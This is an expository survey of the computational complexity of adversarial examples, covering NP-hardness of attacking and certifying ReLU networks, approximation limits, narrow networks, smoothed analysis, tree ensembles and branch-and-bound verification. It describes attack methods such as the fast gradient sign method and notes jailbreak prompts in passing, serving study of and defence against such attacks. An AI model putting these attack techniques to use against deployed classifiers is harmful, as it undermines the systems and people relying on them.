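# The computational complexity of adversarial examples: finding them, certifying against them, and learning despite them

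## Adversarial inputs, learning and computational hardness: the basic definitions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained classifier mislabels it. The best-known cases come from image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, which made GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, change its answer. Speech recognisers and language models have the same weakness. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, count jailbreak prompts, which get a chatbot to ignore its safety training, among the newer forms of attack.

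An attacker wants to find an adversarial example, an engineer may want a proof that a given input has none, and a learning algorithm should produce a classifier for which they are rare. To study mathematically how much computation each task takes, we need definitions from machine learning and complexity theory.

### Classifiers, perturbation maps and robust error

A classifier is a function f that assigns a label to every input. Two labels are enough for most of the theory. An input x is typically a list of n numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and y is its correct label.

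The perturbation map U assigns to each input x the set U(x) of altered inputs the adversary may choose. For images, U(x) is usually a ball, the set of all inputs z whose distance from x is at most some radius ρ. The distance depends on a norm, which measures the size of a change. In the max norm, the size is the largest change to any single coordinate, so U(x) contains every image in which no pixel has changed by more than ρ. In the Euclidean norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the adversary can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. In the general theory, U(x) can be any set, such as all small rotations of an image.

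An adversarial example for the pair (x, y) is then an input z in U(x) with f(z) ≠ y. The robust error of f is the probability that a random example has at least one:

R(f) = Pr [ there is a z in U(x) with f(z) ≠ y ], for (x, y) drawn from the data distribution.

If U(x) contains only x, this is the ordinary error rate. Under this definition, an altered input should keep the label of the original. Another definition, used by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) in the introduction to *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, compares f(z) with the true label of z. The two definitions disagree when an allowed alteration turns the input into a real member of another class.

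### The linear case

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a list of n weights and b is a constant, and outputs the score's sign. An adversary who adds a change η to x, with no coordinate larger than ρ in absolute value, shifts the score by w·η, the sum of the terms w_i η_i. No term can exceed ρ|w_i|, and setting every η_i to ρ times the sign of w_i makes every term reach that limit, so the largest possible increase is ρ times the sum of the |w_i|. Reversing the sign of every η_i lowers the score by the same amount.

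With 10,000 weights of size 0.01 and ρ = 0.01, the sum of the |w_i| is 100, so the worst shift in the score is 1. If each coordinate instead changes by the same amount but with a random sign, the score moves by a sum of 10,000 terms, each +0.0001 or −0.0001. Most of these terms cancel, and the typical total has size √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The worst-case change therefore moves the score a hundred times as far as a typical random one, although both changes are the same size in every coordinate.

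That factor of 100 is the sum of the |w_i| divided by the Euclidean norm of w. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, proved that, up to constants, uniform random noise must be larger than the worst-case change by this same ratio to flip the label with a fixed small probability. The ratio grows like √n for a weight vector that points in a random direction. It is 1 if the classifier looks at a single coordinate, since both the noise and the adversary can then affect the label only through that coordinate. For Euclidean distance, the earlier *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a factor of √n whatever the weights are.

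Noise is a poor defence for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits from images with random noise added, and the networks still misread 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Attacking a linear classifier only requires reading the signs of its n weights. Proving safety is just as easy, because the label of x withstands every change of size ρ if ρ is less than |w·x + b| / Σ|w_i|, and becomes vulnerable at exactly that radius. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses a change of twice that radius, which exactly negates the score. Goodfellow and colleagues used the signs of the weights to attack a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and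 changes of a quarter of the brightness range raised the error to 99%. Since a formula gives the best attack on a linear classifier, any computational hardness must come from nonlinearity.

### ReLU networks

The standard nonlinear classifier is the ReLU network. Each of its units takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z). The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the last layer produces the score. A unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function. These patterns therefore divide the input space into regions with flat faces, and the network is linear on each region.

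Within one region, the best attack is still easy to compute by solving a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints and for which fast algorithms exist. But there can be too many regions to check one by one. A network with 300 hidden units has up to 2^300 on-off patterns, about 10^90, and an attacker may have to know which pattern to aim for to find the best alteration.

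Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that this matters little in practice. Their fast gradient sign method treats the network as linear around x and applies the formula above, with the gradient in place of w. They blamed the vulnerability on networks being too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later reported evidence against this explanation, though not against the attack. It found that an input and its adversarial counterpart lie in different linear regions, and that moving in the attack direction crosses more region boundaries than moving in a random one.

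### Complexity classes and reductions

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the time to solve them grows with the size of the instance. An algorithm runs in polynomial time, which is what "efficient" usually means, if it takes at most about n^k steps on instances of size n, for some constant k. The definitions of the classes below differ in the words "there is" and "for every" that come before an efficient check. The strings c, u, v and r all have length polynomial in n.

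| Class | Form of the problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | An efficient check of the instance alone settles it | Does this network give x the label y? |
| NP | There is a c such that the check succeeds | Does x have an adversarial example? |
| coNP | For every c, the check succeeds | Is x free of adversarial examples? |
| Sigma-2-P | There is a u such that, for every v, the check succeeds | Do some weights leave every training input free of adversarial examples? |
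| BPP | For at least two thirds of all random strings r, the check gives the right answer | Do two algebraic expressions describe the same polynomial? |

The second row has the NP form because a proposed alteration is easy to verify by running the network on it and checking the label. Certification means proving that no allowed alteration changes the label. It has the coNP form, and no single string obviously proves such a claim. BPP is the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve when it may also toss coins. Repeating the algorithm and taking a majority vote makes the chance of error as small as desired.

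*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, illustrates NP with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is quick, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficiently computable function g such that the answer to A on an instance s is "yes" exactly when the answer to B on g(s) is "yes". Anyone who can solve B can then solve A by applying g first, so if A is hard, B is too. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Proofs of NP-hardness usually start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula that joins clauses by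 "and", where each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". To prove that an attack problem is NP-hard, one can reduce 3-SAT to it by turning any such formula into a network and an input for which an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

Whether P equals NP remains open as of December 2026, as Quanta Magazine reports in *Transformation*. A hardness result based on NP-completeness therefore shows only that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem on all instances. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives as reasons that many attempts on NP-complete problems have failed and that one success would put all of NP into P, and adds that neither amounts to a proof. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence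 in P ≠ NP at 96%, after an algebraic analogue of it was proved.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, held that 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. Theorists used it to derive finer lower bounds than P ≠ NP can give. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it, as did Anthropic in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are now unsupported, but Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation does not make them false. NP-hardness results still stand. The refutation also does not give attackers a practical tool. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and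 clauses.

### Worst-case and average-case hardness

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm is correct on every instance of an NP-hard problem, but one may still be correct on nearly all the instances that arise in practice. Software now solves many practical instances of satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem, so Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up.

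Average-case hardness is stronger than worst-case hardness. It means that every efficient algorithm fails with substantial probability on instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. Learning theory often needs average-case hardness because training examples are random draws, but nobody knows how to derive it from P ≠ NP alone. Bubeck and colleagues describe two ways around this problem. One is to assume that some well-studied problem is hard, and the other is to prove hardness unconditionally for a restricted kind of algorithm.

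Many of the hardness assumptions come from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute, but an efficient algorithm given its output on a random input has only a negligible probability of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplication of two large random primes is a familiar candidate, since inverting it means factoring the product. Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the encryptions of two equal-length messages noticeably better than by guessing. If either one-way functions or public-key encryption exists, then P ≠ NP, but the converse is unknown, so a theorem that relies on either assumes more than P ≠ NP.

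### Learning from examples

Leslie Valiant introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning in 1984, and *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) sets out the model. The learner knows a class H of candidate classifiers, such as all halfspaces (the linear classifiers above) or all networks of a given shape. It receives m labelled examples, drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and outputs a classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, this classifier must have error at most ε on new examples from the same distribution. The δ is necessary because the sample may be unrepresentative, and the ε because rare inputs may never appear in it. Robust PAC learning uses the robust error instead of the ordinary one.

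In the realizable setting, some classifier in H makes no error (no robust error, in the robust version). The agnostic setting drops that assumption, and the learner must come within ε of the lowest error of any classifier in H.

The sample complexity is the smallest m that suffices for given ε and δ, whatever the distribution. In ordinary learning it depends on H only through the VC dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that H shatters. A class shatters a set if members of the class can label the set in every possible way. Halfspaces in the plane shatter the three corners of a triangle, since each of the eight labellings comes from some halfspace. They shatter no set of four points, so d = 3, and in n dimensions d = n + 1. Up to constant factors, ordinary PAC learning takes (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one.

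A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper learner may output any classifier, such as a majority vote among several members of H. Servedio counts a learner as efficient only if its output is also quick to evaluate. Proofs of hardness for learners restricted to one form of output can rely on worst-case assumptions such as P ≠ NP, but Servedio explains that proving hardness for all learners requires average-case cryptographic assumptions.

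The most natural proper learner for the robust problem is the robust empirical risk minimizer (RERM), which picks a classifier in H with the fewest robust errors on the training sample. Hanneke and Shaeiri treat it as the formal counterpart of adversarial training. Sample complexity doesn't measure running time, and RERM may take very long to run, because counting the robust errors of even one candidate network requires deciding for each training input whether an adversarial example exists.

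### Four explanations of vulnerability

In 2018 the best defence known for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, still left accuracy below 50% under very small alterations, while ordinary networks exceeded 95% on unaltered images. Bubeck and colleagues listed four mutually exclusive explanations for why every known method failed in this way:

1. No robust classifier exists. For images, human vision is evidence against this, since people seem to classify robustly with few mistakes.
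2. A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too much training data. The obstacle is then sample complexity.
3. A modest sample contains enough information to identify a robust classifier, but extracting it takes too much computation.
4. An efficient learning algorithm exists, and researchers have not found it yet.

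## How hard it is to find an adversarial input in a neural network

Suppose a ReLU network computes a score g(x), and each input coordinate is limited to a range of values, so that the allowed inputs form a box. The yes-or-no problem is whether some x in the box has g(x) > τ, for a given threshold τ. If the box is a max-norm ball around a photograph and scores above τ mean a wrong label, any such x is an adversarial example. When there are several labels, the attacker can take g to be the score of one wrong label minus the score of the right one, and try each wrong label in turn.

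### Membership in NP

The usual way to prove a "yes" is to present the on-off pattern of the units, which takes one bit per unit. Presenting the adversarial input itself is more obvious, but its coordinates are real numbers, and it isn't immediately clear that a few digits are enough to write one down.

The pattern picks out one of the network's linear regions. A linear program finds the maximum of g over the part of this region that lies in the box, and the checker compares it with τ. The maximum occurs at a corner of that part, whose coordinates are fractions with polynomially many digits, so if an adversarial input exists, a short one exists.

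*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) remarks that researchers have been reproving this result for a decade, although it is a special case of a theorem about linear inequalities that Sontag published in 1985. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) avoids the issue of digits by assuming that every input has a fixed number of bits, as image files do.

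### A network that evaluates a formula

To prove hardness, we turn a 3-SAT formula into a network. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact way to do this, with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. Each variable becomes an input coordinate x_i between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A literal is a variable or its negation, and its value is x_i or 1 − x_i respectively. For a clause with literal values l1, l2 and l3, whose mean is L, the network computes

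c = (2/3) [ReLU(l1 − 1/2) + ReLU(l2 − 1/2) + ReLU(l3 − 1/2)] − ReLU(L − 1/3).

The score g is the sum of c over all clauses.

| Literal values | Sum of the first three units × 2/3 | Fourth unit | Clause output c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

When every coordinate is 0 or 1, a satisfied clause contributes 1/3 to g however many of its literals are true, because the fourth unit cancels the surplus from extra true literals, and an unsatisfied clause contributes 0. So g is a third of the number of satisfied clauses.

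The attacker may also choose fractions, so we need to show that fractions never help. Take any x in the box and round it, setting each coordinate to 1 if it is at least 1/2 and to 0 otherwise. Write δ for the distance of a literal value l from the nearer of 0 and 1. Then 2 ReLU(l − 1/2) = l − δ, as one can check separately for l above and below 1/2. If D is the sum of the three distances in a clause, the first part of c equals L − D/3. Since L − ReLU(L − 1/3) is the smaller of L and 1/3, we get

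c = min(L, 1/3) − D/3.

A clause's output is never more than 1/3, and it equals 1/3 if the clause is true after rounding, so in that case rounding has not lowered it. For example, the literal values (0.8, 0.3, 0.4) give an output of about 0.03, and rounding them to (1, 0, 0) raises it to 1/3. If the clause is false after rounding, all three literal values were rounded down to 0. Each distance was then the literal value itself, so D = 3L and the output before rounding was min(L, 1/3) − L, which is at most 0. The output after rounding is 0, so it has not gone down in this case either.

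The maximum of g over the box is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy. With m clauses, it is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most (m − 1)/3 if it is not, so the threshold τ = m/3 − 1/6 separates the two cases. For example, a formula can consist of the eight clauses that contain the same three variables with every combination of negations. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so the maximum of the 32-unit network is 7/3 instead of 8/3.

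This is already an attack problem, in which the box is the max-norm ball of radius 1/2 around the point whose coordinates are all 1/2. At that point every clause contributes −1/6, so the score is below the threshold, and an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The radius doesn't matter, because the first layer can rescale its inputs. An efficient attack that found an adversarial example whenever one existed would solve 3-SAT and so prove P = NP.

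Wurm uses a slightly larger network, with two hidden layers, whose output at a 0/1 input is the number of satisfied clauses. A real-valued input never gives a higher output than the 0/1 input it rounds to, even far outside the box, so the problem remains hard when the attacker can change the input without limit. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label or any wrong label, and also for norms other than the max norm.

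Katz and colleagues gave the first proof of NP-completeness in 2017, when they introduced Reluplex, a program for checking properties of ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in that proof in 2021 and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer.

All these proofs use networks built by hand. Marro and Lombardi say they chose theirs without considering how likely such networks are to arise in practice. Trained networks and restricted kinds of networks may be much easier to attack. An attacker may also accept an approximate answer.

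### Approximate answers

Weng and colleagues proved in 2018 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate, within a factor of 0.99 ln n, the size of the smallest alteration that changes the label. Here n is the number of units in the network, and the size of an alteration is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates.

The highest score in the box is also hard to approximate. Håstad proved in 2001 that, for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses, even if every clause has exactly three literals. In Soltanalian's network, the highest score is m/3 for the first kind of formula and at most (7/8 + ε)m/3 for the second. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can therefore guarantee more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the highest score, for any fixed ε > 0.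 A fraction of 7/8 is easy to reach on this network, because a random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8, so a random corner of the box scores 7/8 of m/3 on average.

For ReLU networks in general, approximating the maximum score within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*). We can see why by subtracting (m − 1)/3 from the score of Soltanalian's network. The maximum is then 1/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0 if it is not. An algorithm that guaranteed even a thousandth of the maximum would therefore reveal whether the formula is satisfiable, which solves 3-SAT. This argument depends on where the zero of the score lies, so we can infer little from it about how large an attack's error typically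 is.

On trained networks, attacks can estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example with little error. Marro and Lombardi tested small networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, for which they could compute the exact distance. The best result from a pool of seven standard attacks overestimated it by 2% to 5% on average.

### Narrow networks

Soltanalian's network needs one input per variable and four units per clause. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved that limiting the size of the layers doesn't make attacks easy. The problem is still NP-complete for networks with four units per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. These networks are deep, with a number of layers that grows in proportion to the number of variables times the number of clauses.

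The construction stores a whole assignment in the base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment (true, false) becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. A ReLU network can only compute continuous functions, so it cannot extract the first binary digit, which jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2. In base 4, numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and numbers that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, so a continuous function can rise from one digit to the other in the gap between them. For each clause, the layers extract the digits one at a time, check whether any of them satisfies the clause, and put each digit back at the end of the number, which restores the input for the next clause.

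Most numbers between 0 and 1 don't encode an assignment, and an attacker could try to exploit them. To detect these inputs, the construction uses the map

F(x) = 4x − 1 if 1/4 ≤ x < 1/2,
F(x) = 4x − 3 if 3/4 ≤ x ≤ 1,
F(x) = 1 otherwise.

F removes a number's leading digit if that digit is 1 or 3, and sends every other number to 1, which F maps to itself. After n applications, the result is 0 exactly for the 2^n numbers that encode an assignment of n variables. Because F has jumps, the network uses a continuous version that replaces them with extremely steep ramps. The ramps create some false zeros, but these all lie very close to valid encodings or to encodings with fewer than n digits, and additional layers turn such inputs into nearly exact encodings. The final output is 0 at some input if the formula is satisfiable, and at least 1/2 at every input otherwise.

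Bournez and colleagues use the same method to transfer Håstad's gap to width 4, showing that for every small η > 0 it is NP-hard to tell whether the lowest output is 0 or at least (1/8 − η)m. At width 1, the score is a monotone function of the input with at most 2L + 2 linear pieces in a network of L layers, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Widths 2 and 3 are open. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026), which is mainly about networks applied repeatedly to their own output, also proves NP-completeness at width 6 for smooth alternatives to the ReLU such as tanh, if the answer may be off by a small tolerance.

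These results assume exact arithmetic. Two encodings of 100 variables can differ by as little as 2 × 4^(−100), or about 10^(−60), but a 64-bit floating-point number holds only about 26 base-4 digits. If the single input were an 8-bit pixel, the attacker could try all 256 values. So although the width-4 result shows that limiting width alone doesn't make the mathematical problem easy, it gives no reason to expect that adversarial inputs are hard to find in a narrow network running on real hardware.

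### Few inputs

When both the depth and the number of inputs d are small, an attacker can list all the linear regions. For example, in a network with two inputs and a single hidden layer of 300 units, each unit switches on or off along a line, and 300 lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions, far fewer than the 2^300 conceivable on-off patterns. With ten inputs, the bound is more than 10^18. In general, a network with h hidden layers of n units has at most about n^(hd) regions. The algorithm of Froese and colleagues lists these regions and solves a linear program on each.

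For any fixed h and d this takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with d. A better algorithm might run in time f(d) × N^c, where N is the size of the instance, f may grow arbitrarily fast and c is a constant. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it has such an algorithm, and FPT is the class of these problems. The class W[1] contains all of FPT, as well as the problem of finding k people in a social network who are all friends with each other, with k as the parameter. Froese and colleagues proved that if FPT ≠ W[1], as most researchers believe, the attack problem is not fixed-parameter tractable even for a single hidden layer.

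The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other by edges. The network has one input per colour. Each node gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. For each colour, the network computes a function of that colour's input that is 0 except for narrow spikes of height 1 at the numbers of that colour's nodes. For each pair of colours, it computes a similar function of the sum of the two inputs, with spikes at the sums that correspond to edges. The score is the total of these k + k(k − 1)/2 functions. It can reach k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains the k connected nodes, and otherwise is at most k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1. Extra hidden layers put the problem at higher levels of a hierarchy that starts with W[1], and with unlimited depth the problem is NP-hard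 even for networks with a single input.

Froese and colleagues also showed that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no method is much faster than listing the regions. The W[1]-hardness result does not depend on that hypothesis.

Listing regions is impractical for photographs with thousands of pixels, so these results matter more for networks with few inputs, such as a controller with a handful of sensors. Even with few inputs, the hard instances are networks whose score has a spike for every node and every edge of a large graph. The proof gives no reason to think that training produces such a score.

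### Random noise on the weights

Hard instances with carefully chosen weights might become easy if the weights change slightly. The simplex method for linear programming, for example, takes exponential time on some specially built instances, but Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that it is fast on average when a little random noise is added to any instance. In this approach, called smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the instance and the running time is averaged only over the noise.

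Soltanalian applied smoothed analysis to ReLU networks with weights and biases between −1 and 1. The analysis adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and bias, then rounds the results and clips them to the range from −2 to 2. An exact verifier always correctly decides whether the perturbed network exceeds the threshold somewhere in the box. Soltanalian proved that, at σ = 2^(−11), or about 0.0005, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every original network unless NP is contained in BPP, meaning that efficient randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP.

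The gap between m/3 and (m − 1)/3 is too small for the proof, because the threshold would be only 1/6 away from either case, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of clauses. Soltanalian therefore starts from Håstad's theorem, in the form where no assignment satisfies more than 9/10 of the clauses of a "no" instance. The maximum is then either m/3 or at most 3m/10, and the threshold 19m/60 is at least m/60 ≈ 0.017m away from both.

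Adding noise to a weight or bias shifts the output, at any point of the box, by at most a constant times the size of the noise, and these constants add up to at most 23m. Gaussian noise with σ = 2^(−11) has an average size of about 0.0004, so the total shift averages at most about 0.009m, roughly half the margin. Large deviations from this average are rare, so the noise changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A fast verifier would therefore yield a randomised algorithm for 3-SAT, which builds the network, adds the noise, runs the verifier with a time limit and uses its answer.

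Experiments with small networks showed the importance of a gap that grows with m. Soltanalian combined up to 128 copies of an eight-clause network and measured how much noise a bound of this kind could tolerate. The tolerable noise hardly changed with the number of copies when every copy contributed to the gap, but it fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of copies when only one did.

The theorem shows that hardness does not come only from exact coincidences between weights. However, an adversary can still choose the original network, and the noise is small compared with the weights. Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not predict how long verification takes for networks trained on a particular kind of data, and that training might create margins that make the problem easier.

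The problem seems to become harder than NP if an adversary, rather than chance, picks the errors in the weights. Wurm proved that the problem is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks without ReLUs and for very small errors, because unknown weights multiply unknown values from the previous layer.

### Networks that are easy to attack

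Several restrictions do make an exact attack efficient.

| Restriction | Exact attack |
|---|---|
| Every unit outputs z itself | Solve one linear program |
| One unit per layer | Compute the few linear pieces of a monotone function |
| Fixed depth and fixed number of inputs | List the regions and solve a linear program on each |
| At most k units can switch within the box | Solve up to 2^k linear programs |
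| The score never decreases when an input increases | Evaluate the network at the upper corner of the box |
| The score is convex and the attacker wants to lower it | Solve one linear program |

Under the first restriction, the network computes a linear function, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reduces the problem to linear programming. It also shows that two ReLUs can replace any linear unit, since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

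The restriction on switching units is the most relevant one for trained networks. If the box is small, many units may stay on or stay off throughout it, and simple bounds on z can often show this. The attacker then has to consider only the patterns of the remaining units, which takes polynomial time if k grows no faster than the logarithm of the network's size.

A ReLU network computes a convex score if all weights after the first layer are nonnegative. An attacker can lower such a score as far as possible with a linear program, but raising it as far as possible can be NP-hard, as an example from Soltanalian shows. Given a graph with an input x_i for each node, let the network add up |x_i − x_j| over all edges, using two ReLUs for each edge. If each input can range from 0 to 1, the score reaches its maximum at a corner, where every input is 0 or 1 and the score counts the edges whose ends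 have different values. The maximum score is therefore the largest number of edges that any division of the nodes into two groups can cut, and computing this number is a classic NP-hard problem.

Marro and Lombardi also mention cases where other researchers found polynomial-time attacks, including classifiers given by the sign of a quadratic polynomial and classifiers for data with independent coordinates.

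### Decision trees and nearest neighbours

A decision tree compares one coordinate at a time with a fixed number and ends in a leaf that gives a score. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, so an attacker can check whether each leaf's box overlaps the box of allowed inputs. This takes time roughly proportional to the size of the tree.

The problem is NP-complete for random forests and boosted trees, which add up the scores of many trees, as Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph showed in 2016. A reduction from 3-SAT is simpler than the one for ReLU networks. It builds a small tree for each clause that tests whether x_i > 1/2 for each of the clause's three variables in turn, and outputs 1 if it finds a true literal and 0 otherwise. The total over m trees can reach m exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Fractional inputs need no separate argument, because the trees only test which side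 of 1/2 each coordinate lies on. The problem is in NP because one can guess a leaf in every tree and check that the corresponding boxes have a point in common. Håstad's gap also applies here, so the maximum total is as hard to approximate as the maximum number of satisfiable clauses. As with the networks, the trees are constructed from a formula rather than trained.

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each input the label of the closest one. An exact attack on it takes polynomial time, even though the boundary between labels can be very irregular. An input z is closer to the stored example p than to q, in Euclidean distance, if |z − p|² < |z − q|². The |z|² terms cancel, which leaves a linear inequality in z. The inputs closest to p therefore form a region with flat faces, and a linear program can decide whether any of it lies in the allowed box. The attacker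 solves one such program for every stored example with a different label, which means fewer than 60,000 programs for the 60,000 training images of the MNIST handwritten digits. If the classifier takes a majority vote among the k closest examples, each possible set of k neighbours has its own region. N stored examples can produce up to about N^k regions, so the attack still takes polynomial time for fixed k but quickly becomes impractical as k grows.

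## How hard it is to certify a network or to train it to be robust

The answer to a certification problem is "yes" exactly when the answer to the attack problem is "no". Attacking ReLU networks is NP-complete, so certifying them is coNP-complete, as Marro and Lombardi point out. If every safe input had a proof of safety as short and easy to check as an adversarial example, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

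### Branch and bound

A complete verifier always reaches the right answer if it has enough time. The leading ones use a method called branch and bound, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a network has three inputs between 0 and 1 and computes the score

g = |x1 − x2| + |x2 − x3| + |x1 − x3|,

with two ReLUs for each absolute value, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The three terms add up to twice the gap between the largest and the smallest input, so g never exceeds 2. If scores above 2.5 mean a wrong label, the network is safe on this box, and the verifier has to prove it.

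The verifier first bounds each unit. The method that needs the least computation passes ranges of values through the layers. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each of the six ReLUs outputs a number between 0 and 1, and g is at most 6. This bound is weak because the method treats the units as independent, although ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) are never positive together. The error grows quickly with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced some of the intermediate bounds with such ranges in networks for handwritten digits. The final bounds changed by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers and by up to 792 in one with six.

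The next step is to relax the ReLU. Let l and u be the bounds on a unit's input z. If l ≥ 0 the unit is always on, and if u ≤ 0 it is always off, so in both cases it is linear. If l < 0 < u, the unit is undecided, and the verifier replaces it with two linear bounds:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for some slope λ between 0 and 1.

The upper bound is the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU's graph on [l, u]. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(t) ≤ (1 + t)/2 and ReLU(−t) ≤ (1 − t)/2. These bounds sum to 1 for every t, so g ≤ 3. In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes such inequalities layer by layer from the score back to the inputs. This produces a linear function of the inputs that bounds the score, and the maximum of that function over a box is easy to compute. Some verifiers also adjust the slopes λ to tighten the bound.

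A bound of 3 doesn't rule out scores above 2.5, so the verifier splits on an undecided unit, considering the cases x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≤ x2 separately. In the first case, |x1 − x2| is exactly x1 − x2, but the bound is still 3, because x1 − x2 can be 1. The verifier then splits on x2 and x3. If x2 ≥ x3, then g ≤ (x1 − x2) + (x2 − x3) + 1 = x1 − x3 + 1 ≤ 2, which completes the proof for that case. If x3 ≥ x2, the bound is still 3, and a third split, on x1 and x3, lowers it to 2. The case x1 ≤ x2 is symmetric, so the proof ends with six cases, one for each order of the three inputs.

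### Where the exponential cost arises

With k undecided units, there can be up to 2^k cases. Adding the scores of twenty separate copies of the example gives a network with 60 inputs, 120 ReLUs and a highest score of 40. To prove that the score never exceeds 40.5, the verifier must lower the bound for every copy from 3 to 2, since a single copy left at 3 raises the total to at least 41. Each copy needs at least two splits, so every case requires at least 40 splits, and there are at least 2^40 cases, or about a trillion.

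Treating the copies separately would be much faster. Once a verifier has proved that one copy's score is at most 2, it can add this inequality, known as a cutting plane, to all the remaining cases. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes and bounds thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, records combinations of on and off units that it has ruled out, so that it can skip them later. If P ≠ NP, however, no collection of such techniques can make a complete verifier run in polynomial time on every network.

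Memory is another limit. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the weights alone of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take about 4 GB. Splitting the weights between two processors reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing any bound. During branch and bound, however, the slopes λ took more memory than the weights.

### What incomplete verifiers give up

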